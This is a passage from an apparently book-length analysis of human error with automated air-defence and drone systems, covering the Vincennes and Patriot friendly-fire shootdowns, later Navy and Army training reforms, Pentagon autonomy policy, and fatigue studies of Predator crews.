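Fogarty suggested that the reports of descent came from a mix-up of numbers. The tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates whenever the voice circuit was free, may have read out only the range, and listeners may have taken the shrinking numbers for altitude. Or the coordinator may have swapped the two figures himself. Navy medical specialists suggested instead that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Clearer displays and stricter wording on the radio would address a mix-up of numbers, but someone who bends evidence toward an expectation also needs a reason to look for evidence against it.

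Some witnesses probably misremembered. One supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet shortly before the missile hit it. According to the recordings, it fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the hit. But other witnesses supported the claim that somebody reported a descent before the captain fired, so faulty memory can't explain the whole discrepancy.

### Why a rested crew could have made the same mistake

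The crew of Vincennes was busy fighting gunboats when the aircraft appeared. One of the ship's guns had jammed with a round in it, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that operators struggled to speak on it. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

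Rogers relied on his air-warfare officer, who was also relaying reports to headquarters by radio. A change to the watch had moved that experienced officer out of his usual seat and put a much less experienced one in it, which removed a second check. The air-warfare officer could have read the altitude on his console, but he explained afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Aegis had the right altitude, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. In this respect the accident was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew believed one another over a machine that was correct.

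Shorter watches would not have given Rogers more time or put altitude on the large screens, and artificial targets might have made matters worse. In signal detection terms, Stark's crew missed a real attack and Vincennes' crew raised a false alarm. Between the two incidents, US commanders had changed the criterion for responding. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the revised rules issued after Stark stressed that captains "do not have to be shot at before responding". That change makes a missed attack less likely but a false alarm more likely, unless crews also get better at telling airliners from attackers.

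Recent experience also suggested a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the region every week. Crews mostly radioed the aircraft that worried them, so their radio traffic was a poor guide to how common airliners were.

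USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had the same airliner on radar. Two of the ship's operators judged the airliner to be a routine flight carrying pilgrims, and their captain decided that it was no threat. The crew of Sides had a slightly easier task, since the aircraft wasn't flying toward them and they weren't in the gun battle. But they were in the same waters and had received the same recent warnings, and they still judged the aircraft correctly.

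The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was close, unidentified and silent, and an attacker could also have been climbing. The recordings don't resolve the disagreement, because Aegis kept no retrievable record of what Rogers and his two chief advisers had displayed on their consoles.

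### How much Aegis may do on its own

People, rather than the Aegis system, controlled every stage of the decision to fire at Flight 655. The regional commander agreed to the engagement, the captain turned a firing key, and a missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order before pressing the button that authorised launch. The ship also had weapons that could operate with less human involvement. One of its two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode that morning, with a separate "hold fire" setting to stop it shooting.

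Aegis crews can set such limits before a target appears by entering "doctrine statements", rules of the form "if a track has these characteristics, take this action". The characteristics might include speed, altitude, range and transponder replies, and the action might be anything from labelling the track to engaging it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings for engagement in his book *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, people carry out the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the system prepares the shot and an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile launches. Only Auto-Special, meant for attacks too fast for people to handle, fires unless somebody intervenes, which puts the crew on the loop, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

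The captain is responsible for approving the rules and deciding which are active, and can delegate authority to fire to the tactical action officer. The exact limits depend on orders the Navy does not publish. The section on combat doctrine in the US Department of Defense's release is blank.

Setting rules in advance lets officers do some of the thinking at a calmer time, when they can discuss how an airliner might resemble an attacker. But the rules still depend on accurate data. A rule that used the identification supervisor's mistaken "F-14" would have repeated his error faster, while one that used the recorded climb and Mode III reply might have prompted the crew to reconsider.

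### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended giving crews the option to show altitude on the large screens and making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also proposed that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. Unlike ordinary signal injection, this makes crews practise telling airliners from attackers as well as detecting them. Fogarty and Crist called for research on how stress affects people in such ships.

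The Navy responded with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that began in 1990 and ran for most of the decade. One group at a Navy laboratory in San Diego built a prototype decision-support display. It graphed each aircraft's altitude against its range, so a climbing airliner left a rising line, and ranked the tracks that needed attention. To counter scenario fulfillment, another panel listed side by side the evidence that an aircraft was a threat and the evidence that it was not, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe either.

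*Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996), by Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins, reports a test of the prototype with eight teams of experienced naval officers. The teams handled simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters, using either their normal displays alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation. They also took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

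Those results are encouraging, but they come from only eight teams. The last finding, more defensive action, also concerns the mistake made on Stark more than the one made on Vincennes, and it is an improvement only if crews don't also take that action against airliners. A simulator can reproduce the crowded screens and the shortage of time, but not the fear of dying.

Other TADMUS researchers worked on training. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise rising stress and to pass on information before colleagues asked for it. They also had some leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), they reported that trained teams improved and outperformed a comparison group in simulated air-defence tasks. On Vincennes, a regular summary might have given someone a chance to say that the aircraft was climbing. It might equally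 have spread the misidentification of the aircraft as an F-14 faster, so the content of the summaries matters as much as their timing.

A third product, Team Dimensional Training, changed the discussion held after an exercise. The team reviews how well its members shared information, spoke on the radio, backed one another up and took the initiative, instead of listening to an instructor's verdict. The Navy's shipboard training organisations adopted the method, which makes it the programme's clearest legacy in the fleet. The prototype display had a less direct influence, informing later console designs without becoming the standard Aegis console. A new display is harder to introduce than a training method that instructors can pass on, because it has to fit into a combat system with its own long upgrade schedule.

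### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea as the jet returned to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The strike group had been defending itself against missiles and drones launched from Yemen, and the cruiser's team mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They said he had a poor grasp of the situation and his combat information centre team could not help him regain a clear one. They also criticised the lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates pressing a superior who seems to be making a mistake. They found that the cruiser had had too few chances to train with the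 rest of the strike group.

Team Dimensional Training is supposed to teach sailors to back one another up, among other skills. The resemblance to Vincennes doesn't prove that the method fails, because a crew can formally complete the training and still have too little practice in applying it. Sailors also change ships every few years, so a team that learned to question its captain in one deployment may have largely dispersed by the next. Each new team has to be taught the habit of speaking up again, whereas an altitude display stays on the ship when the crew changes.

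## Patriot: the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns and the retraining that followed

On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both airmen on board. Ten days later, Army Patriot crews mistook a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The crew of USS Gettysburg later made the same mistake with another Navy F/A-18.

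A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where two soldiers handle the firing decisions. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In 2003 the crews were mainly watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond.

### Where the automatic mode came from

Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, regarded its semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous air-defense missile. The automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it, was a much bigger change. When he asked one of the contractor's engineers where its logic came from, the engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard.

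Safeguard was the first operational American system for shooting down long-range nuclear missiles, and the United States deployed it only briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. This suited a system that would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear attack, with hardly any friendly aircraft to hit. Targets would have been common, and a missed warhead would have done far more harm than a wasted interceptor, so in signal detection terms it made sense to fire on weak evidence.

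Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly jets may share with enemy missiles. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Crews also had few chances to influence an engagement once they had switched on the automatic mode.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after engineers began upgrading the system in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to work through each step, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army left the war very confident in the automatic mode.

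The Army had less reason to be confident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War than it thought. Outside analysts disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. One Scud got through and killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on so long.

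### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises an inquiry that used the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

The aircraft had a transponder that should have answered Patriot's radio queries with an encrypted code called Mode 4. Ground crew tested it before the engines started and it worked. But the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the flight. They thought its power supply had probably failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had no sign of a fault.

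Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

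As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, covering many missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official US military news report, American investigators found no negligence.

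Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry put it at about a minute and Hawley at less than ten seconds, though they may have measured from different points. The crew might have been able to call the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but ten seconds allowed little more than accepting or rejecting the computer's classification. The inquiry also thought that if they had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

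The crew were paying attention, so this was not a failure of vigilance. It is also a doubtful case of automation bias, because the missing transponder reply was consistent with the computer's classification. The evidence that could have corrected the error was elsewhere in the air defence network or would have arrived a little later. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they had little reason to wait for it.

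### The safeguard that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they had the batteries put their launchers in standby instead of switching to semi-automatic mode, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until a launcher returned to ready. The table shows how these settings interact.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | When the computer classifies a track as a missile |
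|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Waits for an operator to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | Ready | Fires unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | Cannot fire |
| Automatic | Returned from standby to ready | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference led Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the battalion's control centre, wanted the batteries to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries' computers were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

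The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile, didn't detect it, and then detected one of the F/A-18s. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

The Patriot could fire automatically only if it was in automatic mode, the computer had classified a track as a missile, and a launcher was ready. Keeping the launchers in standby therefore prevented automatic fire. But once the false track had appeared, returning a launcher to ready was enough to fire the missile, even though the order to do so sounded like preparation.

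This is a form of mode confusion, made worse because the person giving the order was not in the vans where the computers were running. Hawley is unsure whether the director never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Semi-automatic mode would have prevented the error, but it would have slowed the response to a real missile. Another solution would have been a warning, before a launcher returned to ready, that the system would fire at a waiting missile track.

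Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The board knew that the target was an aircraft, while the people on duty had seconds to doubt a system the Army had taught them to trust.

Official accounts describe the start of the incident differently. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control centre, which then wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. In 2007 Hawley also wrote that Patriot had misclassified the aircraft. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because better identification of aircraft might have prevented the launch if the original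 track was of the jet, but would have done nothing about a track that matched no aircraft.

### Hawley's explanation

General Vane had asked about vigilance, but Hawley's team put most of the blame on decisions made long before the crews went on watch. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and information about it did not reach the training courses.

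Hawley quotes the Army's classified inquiries as finding that Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British inquiry used almost the same words. This finding therefore has some further support, although the two countries' investigators shared information and may have used the same evidence.

Crews trained largely by rote, practising procedures until they could perform them smoothly, and commanders took this as a sign of readiness for combat. Hawley argues that this made the operators brittle in the same way as the software, because both handled familiar cases well and unusual cases badly. The Army board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to key positions, and moved them on before they became proficient.

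Training had also narrowed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had declined.

Not all crews trusted the screen completely. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that during the war crews saw false missile tracks that were really friendly aircraft or nothing at all. He describes operators wondering whether a target was real or a "figment of a computer's imagination". If he is right, some operators already knew that Patriot made mistakes, but needed a quick way to check whether a particular track was one.

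In 1992, after the Gulf War, Hawley warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper for the Army's air defence centre. The paper reviewed research on people and automation and urged caution with the automatic mode. He says it had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 2004 a senior technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [the Iraq war]".

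Outsiders cannot easily judge that praise, because the Army first published a version of the paper in 2005, after the accidents. Hawley writes that his field is very good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with a machine but very weak at predicting when and how often they will make them, and he does not claim to have foreseen the timing or number of the accidents.

His best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Even in semi-automatic mode, if operators approve every shot the computer recommends, the result is the same as if nobody were there. Requiring approval protects aircraft only if operators sometimes refuse, and refuse more often when the computer is wrong. Training can help with that, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked the information they needed to refuse with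 good reason.

### How the Defense Science Board saw it

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

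The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the system ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

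The last finding closely matches Hawley's diagnosis. The first two concern equipment, which gets much less attention in his account. That limited attention matters most for the Tornado, because the British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Hawley explains why the crew did not catch the computer's mistake, but the transponder fault helps explain why the computer made it. Better training alone would have left crews dependent on an identification system that often failed.

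The board also pointed out how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while there were only nine ballistic missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which was roughly one for every 20,500 sorties but 18 percent of the units' 11 engagements.

Suppose the Army wanted friendly aircraft to make up no more than 1 percent of engagements, with the same nine missiles to stop. Patriot would then have to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties, a rate about 22 times lower than the actual one. The threshold from the first section shows why a crew should be skeptical when friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles. If missing a missile were as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the evidence for a missile would have to outweigh the evidence for a friendly aircraft by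 about 4,500 to 1. If missing a missile were a hundred times worse, the ratio should still be about 45 to 1.

These are averages over the whole war, and most sorties did not look like missile attacks. Still, they show how a system could be right almost every time and yet be dangerous to trust without question. The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's actions, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would help even if the crew and the computer both made a mistake.

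### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

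In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed technical improvements, including satellite radio for battalion control centres to exchange voice and data with higher headquarters, and software that better identified and classified aircraft and missiles. Both addressed weaknesses that the Defense Science Board had found. Hawley credits the Army with further changes to supervision and training, but considered them incomplete 14 years after the accidents.

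| Area | What changed | What Hawley still criticised in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong | Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script |
| Firing decisions | More oversight before a shot | Authorisation could take too long against ballistic missiles |
| Training content | Cases like those of 2003, and practice in querying the system's classifications | Mostly additions to older courses |
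| Training time | No substantial increase | Too short for such a complex job |
| Crew experience | No lasting solution | Soldiers still left hands-on jobs before becoming truly proficient |

Teaching operators to query the system is the change that most directly addresses unquestioning trust. Trainees learn to look for information that would confirm or disprove the computer's classification, instead of accepting the symbol on the screen as fact. Querying takes time, so it is more useful against a slow aircraft than against a missile seconds from impact.

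A major test in 2006 showed how hard the broader reforms would be. The Army tested new Patriot software with a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, which would take over firing decisions from the vans. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, reports that the test unit finished its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the new software required more of its operators than existing training standards provided.

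When a poorly trained crew makes mistakes, evaluators cannot tell whether the equipment or the training is responsible, so the test results do not show that the new centre was a bad idea. Hawley also saw test planners rewrite events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results even less informative.

Army procedures made the training problem easy to ignore. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracked progress. If the test revealed poor training, the evaluators could inform the responsible commands but could not require a plan. The request to release the new software made little mention of the human problems.

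### Hawley's three requirements

By 2017 Hawley had become less optimistic about highly automated weapons, though he did not oppose them. He set out three requirements for using them prudently.

Users must accept that the system can fail. They should build trust gradually, learning from experience when it works and when it needs closer scrutiny. A crew that has seen Patriot perform well against ballistic missiles has learned little about how it performs among friendly aircraft. Because real failures are rare, soldiers would have to get much of this experience in simulators or exercises.

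Users also need a high level of expertise, which they develop by working through "tough cases" that stretch their understanding. These cases need to go beyond the two 2003 accidents, because crews who study only those may learn to spot a false ballistic missile track and still not know what to do when something else goes wrong. The Defense Science Board had likewise called for training with confusing scenarios and surprises.

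Finally, designers must be able to change the system as they learn how people use it. Hawley describes the usual military approach as an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix the requirements at the start and most realistic testing comes near the end, when it is too late to rethink the design. He told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money on it, leaving soldiers with a problem they could not have solved with a better attitude toward automation.

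### What Patriot soldiers said in 2019

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators. They asked each person to rank eight problems by how badly they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9. Difficulty in using critical information to follow the situation averaged 5.6, insufficient awareness of the system's mode 4.3, and automation bias 3.0.

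Most of the soldiers ranked automation bias low because their training had heavily stressed the danger of accepting a firing recommendation uncritically. This suggests that the post-2003 message had reached them, but it is weaker evidence of how they would behave, since people who trust a machine too much may not realise it. Experienced warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, were more worried than the others and thought operators might still rely on Patriot too much in ways other than the decision to fire. The groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

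The soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, especially on deployment, where they had time and access to the equipment. They said learning to interpret what the system was doing took a lot of training beyond certification. Operators on deployment typically worked shifts of 12 to 24 hours, whereas Mackworth's participants began to miss signals after half an hour. Drzymala and colleagues note that vigilance is hard to train at home because crews there seldom monitor the system for long periods.

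The researchers proposed seven changes:

- Score supervisory skills directly, as well as whether the crew destroyed the missile or protected the friendly aircraft.
- Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, including its limits.
- Give them an early understanding of how the crew, the system and the chain of command fit together.
- Use team discussions of scenarios, away from the equipment, to trace the indirect effects of an action.
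- Teach crews how to divide work and support one another before they start full exercises.
- Show them which data and messages they need to follow the situation, and where these come from.
- Train soldiers in one another's roles before deployment.

Most of these changes deal with knowledge and teamwork, as the soldiers' rankings suggest. None would shorten a 24-hour watch or keep soldiers in the job longer. The study did not test whether the changes improve performance, and it is unclear whether the Army had adopted any of them by 2026. A fair test would put trained and untrained crews through unfamiliar scenarios and count both the friendly aircraft they shot at and the real missiles they missed.

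### Did the Navy simply manage automation better?

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and describe Army practice as biased toward the system and Navy practice as biased toward the human. In their view, differences in doctrine, training and certification can lead organisations to use similar technology very differently, and any of the three can make automation bias part of daily work.

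There is good evidence for this on the Army's side, including its drills, short training and faith in the automatic mode. Aegis captains, by contrast, decide in advance which automatic rules are active and when people must approve a shot. Hawley also thinks organisation matters, and contrasts Patriot units with nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control, whose staff are always wary of small errors. But he adds that several of these organisations had to develop separate subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent institutions, so the Army could not just copy their habits.

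Organisation is only part of the explanation, because the machines also differed. Patriot's automatic mode gave crews far fewer choices than Aegis's settings and doctrine statements did. An Aegis cruiser also has a room full of people with several displays, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was small and worked in a van with poor communications. The planned Fire Coordination Center, which Hawley likens to an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, was partly an attempt to close that gap with equipment and staff.

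Ding offers another explanation, that operators have too little say while contractors develop military software. But he applies it to Vincennes as well as Patriot. A weakness common to both services may help explain why each had accidents, but cannot explain why one would have fewer than the other.

It is also unclear whether the Navy had a better record. Vincennes killed far more people than both Patriot accidents together, and Gettysburg's crew later made much the same mistake as the Patriot battalion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that mishaps can still happen under stress, even in an organisation that works to prevent automation bias. A fair comparison would need to count the friendly aircraft each system tracked, how many of them looked like threats, and how many real attacks its crews stopped. Without those figures, we can tell that the services used automation differently, but not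 how much safer one approach was than the other.

### What Pentagon policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the general rules for weapons like Patriot. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and an update ordered in June 2026 may already have replaced the rules described here.

The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend fixed installations against sudden or overwhelming attacks, from the special approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. That exemption seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode when the system is defending a base.

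The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. In 2003, a display that showed the tactical director the batteries' mode and the waiting missile track might have made him realise what his order would do.

The directive also requires the military services to provide training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders what the system can do and where it fails in realistic conditions. But it does not specify how many hours a crew should train or how long soldiers should stay in the job, the two areas where Hawley found the most persistent shortcomings. It also calls for realistic testing, though the 2006 trial showed that such testing is of little use if the crew is unprepared.

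These rules apply mainly while a weapon is being developed, tested and prepared for use. Commanders introduced the launcher safeguard during a war, within days of the accident, to prevent a repeat. To catch its flaw, someone would have had to test it with a false track before relying on it.

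## Predator crews: boredom on long drone missions

A Patriot crew may have only seconds to judge a track, while the crew of a Predator drone may watch one building for an entire shift. The MQ-1 Predator was a propeller-driven US Air Force aircraft that carried cameras and often missiles. In 2005, crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada flew Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan in three daily eight-and-a-half-hour shifts, and had been flying them around the clock for more than 1,000 days.

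### What the crew does during a shift

A Predator's pilot and sensor operator sit in a ground control station and work with intelligence staff. They normally take over an aircraft already in the air. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) explains that satellite links can delay signals by a second or more, which is too long for flying by hand. A team near the runway therefore launches the aircraft, hands it to the crew in Nevada, and takes it back for the landing.

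The autopilot does the steady flying. The pilot sets the route and watches for faults, and the sensor operator points the camera. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who called 90 percent of the job sheer boredom and described 12 hours of "sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out".

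The crew is doing two kinds of monitoring. Watching the house resembles Mackworth's clock test, because the signal is rare and comes without warning. Watching the aircraft's own systems means supervising a machine that usually works, so complacency is the greater risk. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a drone-control study by Joel Warm and colleagues that found a vigilance decrement like the one seen with clocks and radar screens.

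### Testing crews before and after a shift

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) reports tests on 28 volunteers at Nellis in April and May 2005: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff. The researchers could not interrupt combat missions, so they tested people just before and just after their shifts.

In the main test, which lasted ten minutes, a number appeared in a small window at random intervals of one to ten seconds, and the participant pressed a button as fast as possible. Participants also did mental arithmetic, and the pilots flew a short manoeuvre in a Predator simulator.

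| Measure | Change from start to end of shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Fastest tenth of reactions | 7.1% slower |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower |
| Correct sums per minute | 5.1% fewer |
| Error in airspeed (pilots) | 185% larger |
| Error in altitude (pilots) | 16% smaller |

Average reaction times slowed by only a few hundredths of a second, which would rarely matter to someone watching a house, though long lapses would matter more. Thompson and colleagues attribute the decline to more frequent lapses, which they define as responses slower than half a second. But the number of lapses they counted did not rise significantly between the start and end of a shift, and even the fastest reactions slowed. People seem to have become generally slower, whether or not they also lapsed more often.

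The simulator result is more useful to a designer. Pilots had 90 seconds to descend 300 feet, speed up by five knots and turn 90 degrees, changing all three at a constant rate. Their display showed how fast they were descending and turning, but they had to work out in their heads how fast their airspeed was changing. They did this part of the task much worse by the end of a shift. Their altitude results probably improved because they had practised. Displaying the rate of change in airspeed might have protected tired pilots from this error, although nobody tested this in the study.

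Reactions slowed most on the night shift, when the body is least alert. The study had no comparison group that spent eight hours on busier work, so it's unclear how much of the slowing came from monitoring and how much from the long working day. The results also don't show how many people or vehicles the crews failed to notice on real missions.

### Were the bored operators slower?

Two-thirds of the participants rated their work as at least moderately boring, including 92 percent of pilots and 62 percent of sensor operators. Tvaryanas later overstated the overall proportion by giving the pilots' 92 percent as the figure for all operators.

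Thompson and colleagues report that people who found the job more boring also reacted more slowly. The correlation was about 0.43, so boredom accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in reaction time. The correlation appeared on just one of the two scales that measured boredom with the job. The other scale, a single overall rating, had no significant relationship with reaction time.

It is also hard to blame the slow reactions on boredom during the shift, because people with high boredom scores were already slower than their colleagues before work, by about as much as they were afterwards. They did not slow down significantly more than their colleagues over the shift. Chronic tiredness could have made the same people both slow and bored. If so, better sleep would help them more than a more interesting display.

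### Changing the schedule did not reduce fatigue

Chronic tiredness was common. Fifteen of the 28 participants (54 percent) potentially met the criteria for shift-work sleep disorder, in which working hours that clash with the body's daily rhythm cause insomnia or excessive sleepiness. In a comparison group of AWACS radar plane crews, who deploy often and for long periods, 7 percent did. These figures come from questionnaires, not medical diagnoses, and the comparison group might have differed in other ways.

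The participants reported sleeping about seven hours a day, so staying up too late does not alone explain their fatigue. But many rated their sleep as poor or moderate. The pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying time, and those who had flown more hours did not report more fatigue. A limit on flying hours counts an hour at noon the same as an hour at four in the morning, and it doesn't account for whether someone has had a chance to recover.

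The squadron then changed its schedule. Pilots had been working five days on, one off, five on and three off, and changing shifts every week. Sensor operators had changed shifts every three months. Under the new schedule, everyone worked six days on and three off and changed shifts monthly. The squadron did not fully adopt the practices the researchers preferred because of staff shortages and crew preferences.

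Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 Predator pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue*, 2008). Fatigue was essentially unchanged from the earlier survey. Almost half of the crew members were so sleepy during the day that the researchers expected their performance and safety to suffer.

The new schedule may still have helped, since the workload could have grown and a worse schedule might have left people even more tired. But the change was small. Pilots went from working 10 days out of every 14, or 71 percent of days, to six out of nine, or 67 percent. The researchers also ran several schedules through a computer model that predicts performance from hours of work and sleep, and none did better than the one already in use. They concluded that the main problem was a shortage of staff, which left crews too little time to recover.

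At least one part of the Air Force still had the shortage a decade later. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, studied 72 crew members who flew the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. Their unit had too few people for its missions, so leaders often overrode the rules on rest between flights. Among other measures, the researchers recommended hiring more people and moving from 12-hour to 8-hour shifts.

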